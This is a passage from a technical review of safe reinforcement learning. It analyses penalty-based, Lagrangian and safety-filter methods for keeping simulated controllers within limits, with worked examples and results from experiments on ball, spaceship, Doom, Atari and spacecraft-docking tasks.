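or the largest loss the task can inflict in one step, if that is greater. $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards per step. $D$ is the average length of an episode under the slowest policy that still finishes, starting from the worst state. The controllability $\kappa$ is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the probability of a safe ending. It equals 1 when actions always have the same effect and approaches 0 as chance takes over. In the shortcut example, the reward range is 1, the episode lasts one step and the two policies differ by 1/10,000 in their chance of survival. The formula gives 10,000, which agrees with the inequality when $V$ is 0.

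The formula is better understood as giving a penalty that suffices for every task reward within the range, rather than an exact threshold. *ROSARL* claims that with any smaller penalty the optimal policy is unsafe whatever the task, but a task that already rewards the safe route needs almost no penalty, as in the example of the satellite with a single rewarded point.

Neither $D$ nor $\kappa$ is easy to measure, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues estimate the penalty as the gap between the lowest and highest values the learner has estimated for any state so far. Whenever the learner enters an unsafe state, it replaces the reward with this penalty and continues to learn. If it keeps entering unsafe states by chance, its value estimates fall, the gap widens and the penalty grows.

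The group tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among hazards, with any collision ending the episode. Over ten runs, the method failed far less often than an ordinary learner and two learners with a cost budget of zero, but it earned less reward. This is good evidence that a penalty can outperform a budget when collisions are frequent enough to learn from.

The estimate can remain far too low when crashes are rare. In the shortcut example with $V=0$, refusing always earns 0 and the shortcut earns at most 1. A learner that keeps a table of estimates, all starting at zero, never values the situation below 0 or above 1. The gap therefore stays at 1, and the learner keeps taking a shortcut that only a penalty above 10,000 would deter. The method also covers only unsafe states that end the episode.

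Neither result protects the machine during training, because both theorems describe only optimal policies and the learner has to incur penalties before it finds one. *ROSARL*'s estimate grows only if the learner visits unsafe states. Massiani and colleagues say their analysis does not hold when a neural network represents the values, because the values of viable and irrecoverable states are then no longer independent. Lowering the network's estimate for an irrecoverable state may also lower its estimate for a viable neighbour. They leave open whether a finite penalty is enough in that case.

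Penalties may be more useful before the first flight. If the task reward is zero everywhere, any positive penalty gives viable states a value of 0 and irrecoverable states a negative value, so the viable set is the set of states with value 0. An engineer could compute these values in simulation and use them to build a filter. The computation must be precise, because in the satellite example, with a discount factor of 0.6, some irrecoverable states had values only about 0.005 below zero.

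*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that learning can approach the performance of the best safe policy behind an ideal filter, which blocks only the actions that could take the system out of the viable set. With such a filter, the designer no longer has to choose a penalty but has to know the viable set exactly.

### Adjusting the penalty during training

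Lagrangian methods, which adjust the penalty weight to meet a budget $d$, combine the expected reward $J_r$ and the expected cost $J_c$ in one expression:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi)-d\bigr)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$, which is never negative, is the penalty per unit of cost. For a fixed $\lambda$, the problem is an ordinary one in which the learner receives $r-\lambda c$ at each step. Training proceeds as follows:

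1. Start with $\lambda$ at zero or a small positive number.
2. Run the current policy for a while and measure its average cost, $\hat J_c$.
3. Improve the policy for the combined reward $r-\lambda c$.
4. Replace $\lambda$ with $\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+\eta(\hat J_c-d)\bigr)$, where the step size $\eta$ is a small positive number. This raises the penalty if the policy is over budget and lowers it otherwise.
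5. Return to step 2.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* analyses a rule of this form (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021). *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* uses one with an upper limit on the multiplier (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020).

A choice between two actions shows why the multiplier may never settle. The safe action earns 0 and costs 0, while the risky action earns 1 and costs 1. The budget allows an average cost of 0.1. The best policy within the budget picks the risky action at random 10 per cent of the time and earns 0.1 on average. Under a fixed penalty $\lambda$, a policy that picks the risky action with probability $\theta$ scores

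$$\theta\,(1-\lambda)$$

If $\lambda$ is below 1, the best policy always takes the risk and uses ten times the budget. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the best policy never takes the risk and gets no reward. At exactly 1, every policy scores 0, so the constrained optimum ties with the rest. No fixed penalty therefore makes it the only best policy. Massiani and colleagues construct a similar example to show that penalties alone are unsuited to a budget above zero.

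Calvo-Fullana and colleagues find the same difficulty in a patrol task where an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions. Every fixed set of weights either produces a policy that breaks a requirement or makes all policies equally good.

In the two-action example, a Lagrangian method meets the budget only on average, by switching between two policies. With a step size of 0.5, each round of risky actions raises $\lambda$ by 0.45 and each round of safe actions lowers it by 0.05. Over time, the method always takes the risk in one round out of ten and never takes it in the other nine. When training stops, the designer gets one of these two policies instead of the intended mixture.

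Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run average satisfies the constraints as long as the multiplier keeps changing. They therefore give the policy the current multiplier as an extra input and keep updating it in operation. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) uses the same idea. Without the multiplier as an input, the policy has to relearn its behaviour at every switch. In one of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' runs, the policy switched about 8,000 rounds after the multiplier had passed the critical value, which made the temporary violation larger.

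The objection to fixed penalties doesn't apply when the budget is zero. In the two-action example, the best policy then never takes the risk, and any fixed $\lambda$ above 1 makes it the only optimal policy. Massiani and colleagues explain that a zero budget reduces the problem to an ordinary one restricted to the viable set, where random choices aren't needed.

Lagrangian methods still have trouble with a zero budget. Costs are never negative, so the rule in step 4 can raise the multiplier but never lower it. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' proof also does not apply, because it requires some policy that stays strictly below the budget.

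The multiplier must also grow large enough to satisfy the inequality. For the shortcut that crashes once in 10,000 attempts, it must reach 10,000 when $V$ is 0. If the engineer updates the multiplier after every attempt with a step size of 1, each crash raises it by 1, so reaching 10,000 takes about 10,000 crashes. A step size of 1,000 reduces this to about ten crashes, but a few more can then push the penalty, which never decreases, well above the necessary level.

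Zhang and colleagues note that two earlier multiplier methods could not guarantee that the policy would stay within the budget during training. Their algorithm limits how much each update can change the policy, which gives an approximate upper bound on violations throughout training. But the bound applies to the average cost, and it allows that average to exceed the budget by an amount that grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 for a discount factor of 0.99.

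### Whether a single reward can express a constraint

The two-action example bears on the reward hypothesis, the claim that maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal can express every goal. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, raised constrained problems as a challenge to it. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, prove that rewards based only on the current state and action cannot express a class of problems that includes constrained ones. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for other kinds of task, and gives efficient algorithms that decide whether a suitable reward exists and construct it if so.

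*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) traces the conflict to two axioms of rational choice that any expected reward satisfies. The independence axiom requires a preference between two options to stay the same when each is mixed with a third option in the same proportion. A budget can violate this. With the budget of 0.1, the designer prefers taking the risk 10 per cent of the time to always taking it, because always taking it is over budget. Now suppose each policy applies in only 5 per cent of cases and the safe action is taken in the rest. The two mixtures take the risk 0.5 and 5 per cent of the time, so both are within budget. The designer's preference reverses, because the mixture that includes constant risk-taking earns ten times as much.

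With a zero budget this reversal cannot happen, because a policy that sometimes crashes is unacceptable however rarely it is used. A suitable reward can then exist even when the dynamics are random. *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints* (Zeitler, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites a theorem for systems with finitely many states. If some policy can keep the system within a given set of states forever, then some modified reward has an optimal policy that also keeps it there and earns as much of the original reward as any safe policy can.

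The theorem does not cover requirements to eventually reach a state. For instance, an aircraft that earns reward while flying but must eventually land can always earn more by landing one step later, so there is no best policy.

A zero budget instead conflicts with the continuity axiom. Suppose a designer prefers a fast safe flight to a slow one, and a slow one to a crash. Continuity requires that, at some crash probability, a gamble between the fast flight and the crash is as good as the slow flight. A hard constraint rules out the gamble at any nonzero crash probability, whereas an agent with a finite penalty accepts it once $p$ falls below $b/(C+V)$. In a finite system, the designer can make the penalty large enough that the agent rejects the gamble even at the smallest crash probability that occurs, but no finite penalty is large enough for every system.

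*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the accumulated cost to the state and penalises any run that exceeds its cost limit. A large enough finite penalty keeps the average cost of every optimal policy within the limit, while an infinite penalty enforces the limit on every run. A learner cannot average an infinite penalty with ordinary rewards, so in practice the designer has to block unsafe actions, for example with a mask or filter.

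## Ball and spaceship simulations: shaped rewards against a safety layer

In an early experiment, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) compared a penalty with an enforced limit on the same simulated tasks. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* describes how they trained a learner to move a ball or a small spaceship to a target without leaving a bounded region. They counted no violations in any of 40 runs with the enforced limit, whereas a significant share of episodes with a penalty ended at the boundary at every setting they tried.

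### Four tasks and three learners

In the two ball tasks, the learner sets the ball's velocity directly. The ball moves along a line of length 1 in one task and inside a cube with sides of length 1 in the other. A target jumps to a new random position every two seconds. The reward is 1 when the ball is exactly on the target and falls to 0 at a distance of about 0.32. An episode lasts up to 30 seconds but ends immediately if the ball leaves the line or cube.

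In the two spaceship tasks, the learner controls the thrust of two engines, so the ship keeps drifting when they are off. One task takes place in a corridor between parallel walls 1 unit apart, the other in a diamond-shaped arena. The only reward is 1,000, for reaching the target. An episode ends when the ship reaches the target, when its bow touches a wall, or after 15 seconds in the corridor and 45 in the arena.

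Dalal and colleagues used the same learning algorithm throughout, a standard one for continuous actions called DDPG, and ran it in three versions:

- The unprotected learner had only the task reward.
- The learner with a shaped reward received −1 in the ball tasks, or −1,000 in the spaceship tasks, whenever it was within a chosen margin of a boundary.
- The learner with a safety layer had a filter that replaced each unsafe action with the nearest action that the filter's model predicted to be safe.

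### How the safety layer corrects an action

The safety layer monitors one signal for each boundary, such as the ball's position along one axis. Let $z_i(s)$ be the present value of signal $i$ and $z_i^{\max}$ its limit. The layer predicts the value in the next state $s'$ as

$$z_i(s')\approx z_i(s)+g_i(s)^\top a$$

where $g_i(s)$ lists how much the signal changes per unit of each component of the action $a$. A neural network with a single layer of ten hidden units calculates these sensitivities from the state. Dalal and colleagues fitted it to recorded steps before training began, by minimising the squared error of the predicted signal.

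If the policy chooses the action $\mu$, the layer solves

$$\min_a\ \tfrac12\|a-\mu\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad z_i(s)+g_i(s)^\top a\le z_i^{\max}\ \text{ for every } i$$

When $\mu$ already satisfies every limit, the layer leaves it alone. Now suppose that $\mu$ would break one limit. Moving the action at right angles to $g$ does not affect the predicted signal, so the shortest correction is along $g$ and has the form $a=\mu-\lambda g$. Substituting this into $z+g^\top a=z^{\max}$ and solving for $\lambda$ gives

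$$\lambda=\max\left(0,\ \frac{z+g^\top\mu-z^{\max}}{g^\top g}\right),\qquad a^*=\mu-\lambda g$$

The numerator is the amount by which the policy's action would overshoot the limit.

Suppose the signal near a slanting wall is 0.86, its limit is 0.90, and its sensitivities to the two engines are 0.08 and 0.06. The policy chooses thrusts of 0.9 and 0.4. The predicted signal is then $0.86+0.072+0.024=0.956$, which is 0.056 above the limit. Since $g^\top g=0.01$, $\lambda=0.056/0.01=5.6$, and the corrected thrusts are $0.9-5.6\times0.08=0.452$ and $0.4-5.6\times0.06=0.064$. These bring the predicted signal to exactly 0.90, so the ship still moves towards the wall, but only as far as the limit.

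With several limits, Dalal and colleagues calculate $\lambda$ for each and apply only the largest correction. This method is exact if no more than one limit requires a correction at a time. In a corner, a correction for one wall could push the ship into another, although they report no trouble there. *CALOS* (2026), a safety layer for quadrotors, applies five limits jointly to the three components of the torque. Its calculation has a solution only when some torque satisfies all five limits.

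### Results by task

Dalal and colleagues first searched for the best margin for the shaped reward. They tried six values from 0.08 to 0.23, with ten runs of each, and counted violations in an evaluation episode after every training episode. The best margin differed between tasks, and widening the margin had no consistent effect.

One reason may be that the widest margins conflicted with the task. The ball's target can appear anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8 on each axis, so with a margin of 0.23, the penalised band contains 10 per cent of targets in the one-dimensional task and 27 per cent in the three-dimensional task. A ball that reached one of these targets received a reward of −1 instead of +1.

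They then compared the shaped-reward learner, using its best margin for each task, with the unprotected learner and the learner with the safety layer. In the ball tasks, the unprotected learner reached a reasonable reward on the line, but only its better runs did so in the cube. Shaping the reward improved the results in both tasks and reduced violations. The learner with the safety layer earned the most reward, learned fastest and had no violations.

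In the spaceship tasks, the unprotected learner never found a reasonable policy, and shaping made its returns highly negative. Only the learner with the safety layer reached the target reliably, and it again had no violations.

The negative returns partly reflect how Dalal and colleagues calculated them. The task reward is never negative, so a return below zero must include the penalties. A ship that spends ten steps near a wall loses almost 10,000, nearly ten times the reward for reaching the target. Touching the wall ends the episode and stops these losses, so crashing may even become worthwhile, as it did with the negative step rewards in the previous section. Dalal and colleagues varied the width of the margin but not the size of the penalty, so the experiment shows only that one kind of shaping failed. A smaller penalty, or a single penalty for crashing, might have done better.

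The safety layer also benefited from the design of the tasks. Every crash sent the unprotected ship back to a starting position, often before it had found the only reward available. With the safety layer preventing crashes, the ship had the whole episode to search a small enclosed area. Blocking unsafe actions is less likely to speed up learning when rewards are frequent or episodes continue after a violation.

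### Where the safety model's data came from

The violation counts leave out violations during data collection. To fit the safety layer's model, Dalal and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes per task in which the object started at a random position and took random actions until it violated a limit or ran out of time. In the arena, this could take up to 12.5 hours of random thrust. The learner with the shaped reward had no comparable preparation.

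Dalal and colleagues defend this procedure by comparison with industrial plants. A data centre can set its temperature limit well below the dangerous level and switch to a cautious backup controller when the temperature reaches that limit. Crossing the limit then reduces efficiency somewhat but does no damage. The argument works only if the backup controller can still bring the system back from the limit.

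They also suggest using a plant's existing operating logs, which would avoid random trials. However, when they collected data by holding one random action for a whole episode, the model predicted the signals more accurately but the safety layer performed worse. Logs from a careful operator may likewise contain too little variety, and an engineer could not detect this from the prediction error alone.

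The counts also come from the evaluation episodes. DDPG normally adds random noise to its actions to explore during training and leaves it out during evaluation. Dalal and colleagues claim that the safety layer prevented violations during training, but their counts are weaker evidence for this than for the safety of the policies when evaluated between training episodes.

### Why one step is not enough with momentum

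A ball whose velocity the learner sets directly can stop at any moment, so every position inside the region is viable. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, calls such systems passively safe and notes that even naive position limits prevent collisions in them. The ball tasks are therefore an easy test of a safety layer.

The spaceship needs room to stop, like the sinking aircraft in the opening section. If its maximum deceleration is $u$ and it approaches a wall at speed $v$, it must be at least $v^2/(2u)$ away.

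The linear prediction does not account for the ship's drift. With the engines off, $a$ is zero, so the formula predicts that the ship will stay where it is, however fast it is moving. Thrust also barely changes the ship's position within one step. The safety layer therefore does little until the ship is very close to the limit or past it, and then applies strong thrust away from the wall. Dalal and colleagues allow for momentum by placing the limit 0.05 short of the wall.

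Suppose the ship can accelerate at up to 1 unit per second squared, and the controller acts 20 times a second. The ship is 0.06 from the wall and drifting towards it at a speed of 0.5 with its engines off. The layer predicts no movement and does not intervene. One step later, the ship is 0.035 from the wall and 0.015 beyond the limit. Full reverse thrust shifts its position by only 0.00125 in one step, so the formula gives a correction 12 times the available thrust. Even at full reverse thrust, the ship needs a distance of 0.125 to stop, so it hits the wall at a speed of 0.42.

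Under these assumptions, a gap of 0.05 is enough only for speeds below about 0.32. The ships in the experiment presumably stayed slow enough for their gap, partly because the simulation damped their motion. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs "reasonable slack" when the machine has inertia.

The missing drift may also explain why holding one action for a whole episode produced a worse safety layer. If the thrust never changes, the ship's speed depends closely on it, so the model can predict the movement well by attributing it all to the current thrust. But most of the movement comes from earlier thrust, which the current action cannot undo.

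A one-step check can work if the signal includes the stopping distance. Instead of limiting the position alone, an engineer could limit $v^2/(2u)-d$, the stopping distance minus the distance to the wall. Full braking keeps this quantity constant, so the available thrust is always enough to stop it rising. But the engineer must know $u$ and include the drift in the prediction. Kim notes more generally that a calculation that omits the machine's real thrust limits may require a correction the machine cannot deliver, and then its guarantee no longer applies.

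### HASARD: learners that stop attempting the task

A large penalty can make a learner too cautious to attempt its task. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), in *HASARD*, measured this effect in six tasks built on the video game Doom, where the learner sees only a first-person image. They tested versions of PPO, another standard learning algorithm, that ignored penalties for unsafe behavior, subtracted them from the reward, or adjusted their weight by a Lagrangian method.

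In the usual version of each task, the learner has a cost budget per episode. In the hard version the budget is zero, and a violation either ends the episode and forfeits its rewards or causes a severe loss in the game. Nothing blocks an unsafe action, so "hard" here refers only to the consequences, which the learner still has to discover by trial and error. The table gives average rewards over five runs on the easiest level.

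| Task | Lagrangian, usual budget | Lagrangian, hard | Fixed penalty, hard | Costs ignored, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver weapons without overloading | 7.51 | 0.01 | 5.19 | 13.97 |
| Collect items without touching lava | 42.40 | 1.15 | 0.65 | 15.47 |
| Collect health items and avoid poison | 36.37 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 18.09 |
| Shoot targets and spare bystanders | 29.09 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 10.12 |
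| Descend a cave without a harmful fall | 147.24 | 194.40 | 37.00 | 38.40 |
| Blow up barrels without harming anyone | 21.49 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 3.73 |

The Lagrangian learner's reward fell to almost zero in five of the six tasks. The harsher rules account for part of this drop, since even the reward of the learner that ignored costs fell from 78.61 to 10.12 in the shooting task. Under the same rules, the Lagrangian learner's reward was only 0.15, and most of the gap between the two is probably due to over-caution. Even so, the Lagrangian learner was not fully safe, since its average cost reached zero only in the weapons task.

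The cave was an exception, probably because every small descent there earns a reward. The steps on its staircase are 24 units high and falls of less than 96 units do no damage, so the learner could earn rewards without taking risks. The learner's average cost was 0.65, compared with 10 for the learners that simply jumped. If every harmful fall adds 10 to the cost, it still had a harmful fall in about one episode in 15.

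In the weapons task, the learner with no penalty did best. It learned to leave heavy weapons behind because overloading made it drop everything it carried. The episode continued after the mistake, so the learner could experience the loss many times and adjust.

Tomilin and colleagues also varied the size of the fixed penalty under the usual rules. In the health-item task, multiplying the cost by 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 gave rewards of 94.94, 57.04, 18.30 and 0, while the average cost fell from 50.49 to 0.03. The last doubling removed almost all the remaining violations by stopping the learner from collecting anything.

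Raising the difficulty gradually may reduce over-caution. In the same task, a learner trained on the easy, medium and hard levels in turn earned 18.82 on the hardest level, while one trained only on the hardest level for the same number of steps earned 6.65. Both used the usual budget. Tomilin and colleagues suggest also lowering the budget gradually to zero, but have not tested this.

HASARD did not include a filter, so it does not show that enforcement would have earned more.

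### Guardian: exploring freely behind a filter

In *GUARDIAN*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid over-caution by separating exploration from safety. Their learner chooses actions based on reward alone, and another component, the guardian, replaces each forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. The designer specifies which actions are permitted in each state.

The guardian also affects how the learner estimates an action's value, which depends partly on the rewards expected to follow. If that estimate includes later actions that the guardian would replace, the learner overvalues states where high rewards require forbidden actions. Cai and colleagues therefore calculate future rewards over permitted actions only, a method they call a guarded backup.

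They tested the method on 26 Atari video games, with recorded games to learn from and 100,000 steps of play in each. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1, it averaged 3.02, compared with 2.07 for RLPD, the method it extends. In a separate comparison of safety methods on five games, it had the highest score in each. These are three of the five:

| Method | Seaquest | Ms. Pac-Man | Bank Heist |
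|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1,894 | 3,124 | 473 |
| Filter on actions only | 2,150 | 3,427 | 613 |
| Lagrangian method | 2,450 | 3,946 | 846 |
| Guardian | 3,062 | 4,686 | 1,346 |

The Lagrangian method did better than filtering actions alone in all five games. In another test, a learner with such a filter went about as long before its first violation as one with the full method, but its score collapsed partway through training. A filter can keep individual actions safe while learning fails. Dalal and colleagues' safety layer may have avoided this because it was the last layer of the policy, so training could account for its corrections.

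The safety evidence for Guardian is less convincing. In Seaquest, a submarine game, its median time to the first violation was 9,634 steps, compared with 4,156 for the best alternative. A complete, correctly enforced rule would have prevented all violations, so either the rule missed some unsafe actions or the test ran the policy without the guardian.

The scores are also open to doubt, because the method earned 7,245 in Seaquest in the main results but 3,062 in the comparison of safety methods, and two figures still have the placeholder caption "ready to fill". *Provably Safe Offline-to-Online RL* (Cai, Zhang and Wang, 2026), the published conference version, reports the same headline average.

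Guardian does not have to learn the safety rule because it assumes that the designer already has it. The algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from a cautious policy, which an engineer can obtain from past data or a simulator. It learns a model of the machine and tracks how uncertain that model is. It explores actions that might turn out well, but returns to the cautious policy when, given that uncertainty, they could be dangerous. The paper proves that this keeps the machine safe throughout learning. The engineer needs a trustworthy cautious policy before the first trial, but does not have to collect data by acting at random.

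## Simulated spacecraft docking: 880 agents trained with and without a filter

Dalal and colleagues designed both the safety layer and the penalties they compared it with, and they tuned the penalties very little. Hamilton, Dunlap, Johnson and Hobbs tried to compare penalties and filters on equal terms in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 agents on simulated control tasks and concluded that penalties generally mattered more than filters.

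Hamilton and colleagues were responding to unfair comparisons in earlier work. When they reran published methods for safe learning from the original code, they found that some studies had started the safe learner from easier positions or tuned only its settings. Others had made the ordinary learner carry on after a crash, so it also had to learn how to recover. When they corrected for these differences, almost all of the claimed improvement disappeared. They do not name the studies, so this finding is hard to check. They also criticise papers that report a single training run, since luck can decide whether an agent learns anything.

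In their own study, every agent in a task faced the same range of starting positions. They trained ten agents for each of 88 set-ups, giving each of the ten a different random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in a run. They then tested each agent 100 times with a filter and 100 times without one.

### A pendulum and a spacecraft with a speed limit

The simplest task, keeping a pendulum within 1 radian (57 degrees) of upright for ten seconds, was too easy to separate most of the methods. With PPO, the algorithm used in HASARD, agents in three of the four reported configurations averaged between 987 and 988 out of 1,000, and the filter never intervened in their tests. Agents in the fourth configuration learned from the filter's commands instead of their own. They averaged 851 with the filter, which intervened about 28 times per test, and 307 without it.

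In the docking tasks, a 12-kilogram spacecraft starts at rest between 100 and 150 metres from another. It must come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres a second, and arriving faster counts as a crash. The agent sets the thrust once a second, in two dimensions in one task and three in the other. An episode also ends if the spacecraft drifts more than 200 metres away or takes longer than 1,000 seconds.

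On the way in, the ship should obey a speed limit that falls with the distance $d$ in metres:

$$v_{\text{limit}}=0.2+0.00205\,d$$

The speed limit is 0.51 metres a second at 150 metres and 0.24 at the edge of the docking zone. A ship that flew exactly at the limit would arrive in about 250 to 360 seconds, depending on where it started. Speeding does not end the episode, and an agent that speeds and then brakes in time still counts as successful.

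All the agents earned 0.0125 points for each metre of approach and 1 point for docking, and lost 1 point for crashing, leaving the area or running out of time, so even the plain baseline had a crash penalty. Hamilton and colleagues varied an extra penalty for speeding, which deducted at least 0.1 points for every second above the limit.

### Four kinds of filter

The four filters differ in how they define the safe set and in what they do when a command would take the spacecraft out of it. An explicit filter uses a formula for the safe set that engineers worked out in advance. An implicit filter tests each state by simulating the backup controller, as Auto GCAS does. The explicit version needs less computing in flight, but engineers may struggle to find a formula that isn't overly cautious.

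When a command fails the check, a switching filter (a "simplex" filter in the paper) hands control to the backup controller. A smallest-correction filter instead executes the safe command closest to the agent's, as Dalal and colleagues' safety layer does. It also restricts how quickly the ship may approach the limit. If $h$ is the margin, here the speed limit minus the ship's speed, the command must satisfy

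$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha(h)$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but once it reaches zero it may not shrink at all.

Suppose the ship is 100 metres away and closing at 0.35 metres a second, and the speed limit at that distance is 0.405. The agent commands a thrust of 0.5 newtons, which would raise the speed to 0.39 within a second. A switching filter allows this because the speed would stay within the limit. A smallest-correction filter with $\alpha(h)=0.1h$ cuts the thrust to about 0.06 newtons. Smallest-correction filters therefore intervene earlier and more often, but usually more gently.

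### Five ways to train

Hamilton and colleagues combined filters and penalties in five training configurations:

- The plain baseline had neither a filter nor a speeding penalty.
- The penalty-only agent had the speeding penalty and no filter.
- The filter-only agent trained behind a filter. The algorithm recorded the agent's own command, even when the filter had replaced it.
- The agent with a filter and a penalty also lost 0.001 points for each intervention.
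- The corrected-action agent trained behind a filter, and the algorithm recorded the filter's command as if the agent had chosen it.

Hamilton and colleagues ran each configuration with PPO, which learns only from the current policy's own flights, and with SAC, which also reuses older flights and favours varied actions. SAC almost never learned to dock, and its best success rate in any configuration was 11 per cent, so we can learn little about safety methods from its docking results. They explain that the rewards had been chosen with PPO in mind.

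The table gives PPO's success rates in two-dimensional docking. The first number in each cell is the rate with the filter on during the test, and the second is the rate with it off.

| Training | Explicit switching | Explicit smallest correction | Implicit switching | Implicit smallest correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | 0.60 / 0.47 | 0.61 / 0.37 | 0.73 / 0.27 | 0.49 / 0.20 |
| Penalty only | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.68 / 0.69 | 0.91 / 0.93 | 0.78 / 0.76 |
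| Filter only | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.96 / 0.23 | 0.92 / 0.34 | 0.96 / 0.19 |
| Filter and penalty | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.93 / 0.80 | 0.73 / 0.46 | 0.95 / 0.77 |
| Corrected actions | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.02 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

With the explicit switching filter, the agents trained with both a filter and a penalty had the highest unaided success rate, at 0.89 compared with 0.68 for penalties alone. But this gap could be due to chance. The plain and penalty-only agents trained without any filter, so the four columns repeat the same training for them, yet the unaided success rate of the penalty-only agents ranges from 0.68 to 0.93. The advantage of penalties over the plain baseline is much more reliable, because it is at least 0.2 in every column.

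The success rates also don't show how long agents spent above the speed limit. With the filter off, the plain agents in the first column exceeded it for 132 of 261 seconds, and the filter-only agents for 155 of 230. The penalty-only agents exceeded it for only about 1 of 759 seconds, but they took more than twice as long as the limit required.

Learning from corrected actions failed completely. Hamilton and colleagues think the constant corrections kept the agents from exploring alternatives. Another possible explanation is that PPO assumes the actions it learns from came from its own policy. With the explicit switching filter, the agents' commands became so extreme that the average correction was 12.8, although each thrust should lie between −1 and 1.

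### Dependence on the filter

Hamilton and colleagues call an agent dependent if it needs the filter to be safe and successful. The filter-only agents trained with the implicit switching filter docked in 92 per cent of tests with the filter and 34 per cent without it. Those trained with the smallest-correction filters docked in 96 per cent of tests with the filter and about 20 per cent without it.

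Agents come to depend on the filter because it removes the consequences of a bad command. If the ship is flying at the speed limit and the agent thrusts ahead, a smallest-correction filter reduces the thrust to almost nothing. The ship then moves in much the same way as if the agent had coasted, and the agent earns the same reward, so it has no reason to learn that thrusting is a mistake.

The flight times fit this explanation. With the explicit smallest-correction filter on, the filter-only agents docked after 327 seconds on average, close to the fastest approach that the speed limit allows. The filter intervened in 288 of those seconds, presumably because the agents kept thrusting towards the target and left the filter to hold their speed down. With the filter off, their flights ended after 137 seconds, usually in failure.

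The drop in success when the filter is turned off can also understate how much agents depend on it. The filter-only agents trained with the explicit switching filter docked almost as often without it, but they exceeded the speed limit for two thirds of the flight, so they had not learned to stay within the limit themselves.

Penalising interventions makes coasting earn slightly more than commanding a thrust that the filter corrects, so the agent can learn the difference without breaking the limit. In the table, adding the penalty raised the unaided success rate from 0.23 to 0.80 with the explicit smallest-correction filter, and from 0.19 to 0.77 with the implicit one.

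With the implicit switching filter, however, the rate rose only from 0.34 to 0.46. The penalty was probably too small. These agents triggered 108 interventions per flight, which reduced their reward by about 0.11 points, while a successful docking added between 2 and 2.6.

With the explicit switching filter, the penalised agents triggered only about one intervention per flight. Hamilton and colleagues recommend this filter for training and suggest that it works well because it intervenes at the last moment, leaving the agent free to explore. Another possible reason is that the filter lets some speeding through, so agents still incur the penalty for it. Filter-only agents using this filter docked in 85 per cent of tests but averaged −22.5 on test scores, which include the penalties. Their 242 interventions lowered the score by only 0.24 points, so most of the loss must have come from speeding.

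An agent trained with penalties would probably have lost at least 0.1 points for each second of such speeding, a hundred times the deduction for an intervention. The filter's apparent advantage may therefore come partly from speeding it failed to prevent, which exposed agents to the larger penalty. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size for future work.

A faulty filter can also keep agents from completing the task. In three-dimensional docking, the implicit smallest-correction filter intervened at every step. Penalty-only agents docked in 80 per cent of tests without it and 3 per cent with it. With this filter on, agents from three different configurations had identical average scores and flight times, so their commands apparently had no effect.

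### How far the result supports penalties

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that shaping the reward is generally more important than safe exploration. They rank penalties without a filter as most effective, and recommend combining a filter with a penalty when training itself must be safe. Their experiment is good evidence that an agent can learn a speed limit from penalties, but several of its features make the result harder to apply to an aircraft.

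The ranking depends on testing the agents without the filter. With the filter left on, the filter-only agents docked in 85 to 96 per cent of tests, compared with 68 to 93 per cent for the penalty-only agents flying without it. An engineer who plans to keep the filter in service has less reason to prefer the penalty-only agent.

Violations in training also had no physical consequences. Each PPO agent practised docking for about 1.06 million simulated seconds, or 12 days of flight, and could speed and crash any number of times, whereas a real spacecraft would have been lost early on.

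Most of the violations were easy to recover from, too. The thrusters can slow the ship by 0.083 metres per second every second, about 80 times faster than the speed limit falls during an approach. A ship 150 metres away and moving at twice the limit needs only about 6 metres to stop. The diving fighter needed 750 metres to recover, and it hit the ground several seconds after the mistake. In docking, the agent receives the penalty within a second of the mistake and can correct its speed straight away and continue, so penalties should work well.

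Like the filter, the speeding penalty relies on the designers already knowing which speeds are safe at each distance. The experiment therefore tests two ways of using a known limit, not whether an agent can discover one from crashes. The plain baseline, which had only the crash penalty, did poorly.

### Faster learning behind a filter

Later experiments provide stronger evidence that filters speed up learning. In *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024) trained agents on a harder task: flying around another spacecraft and inspecting points on its surface. Each agent controlled its position and orientation. It had to avoid collisions, excessive speed and overheating, keep its camera pointed away from the Sun, and keep its battery charged.

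Agents with a filter inspected almost every point from the start of training, while those without one inspected very few at first. The filter prevented the crashes, escapes and flat batteries that would have ended episodes early, much as the safety layer did for Dalal and colleagues' spaceship. By the end of training, both groups completed the task. The trained agents broke a limit 4.7 per cent of the time without a filter, compared with 0.2 per cent with one.

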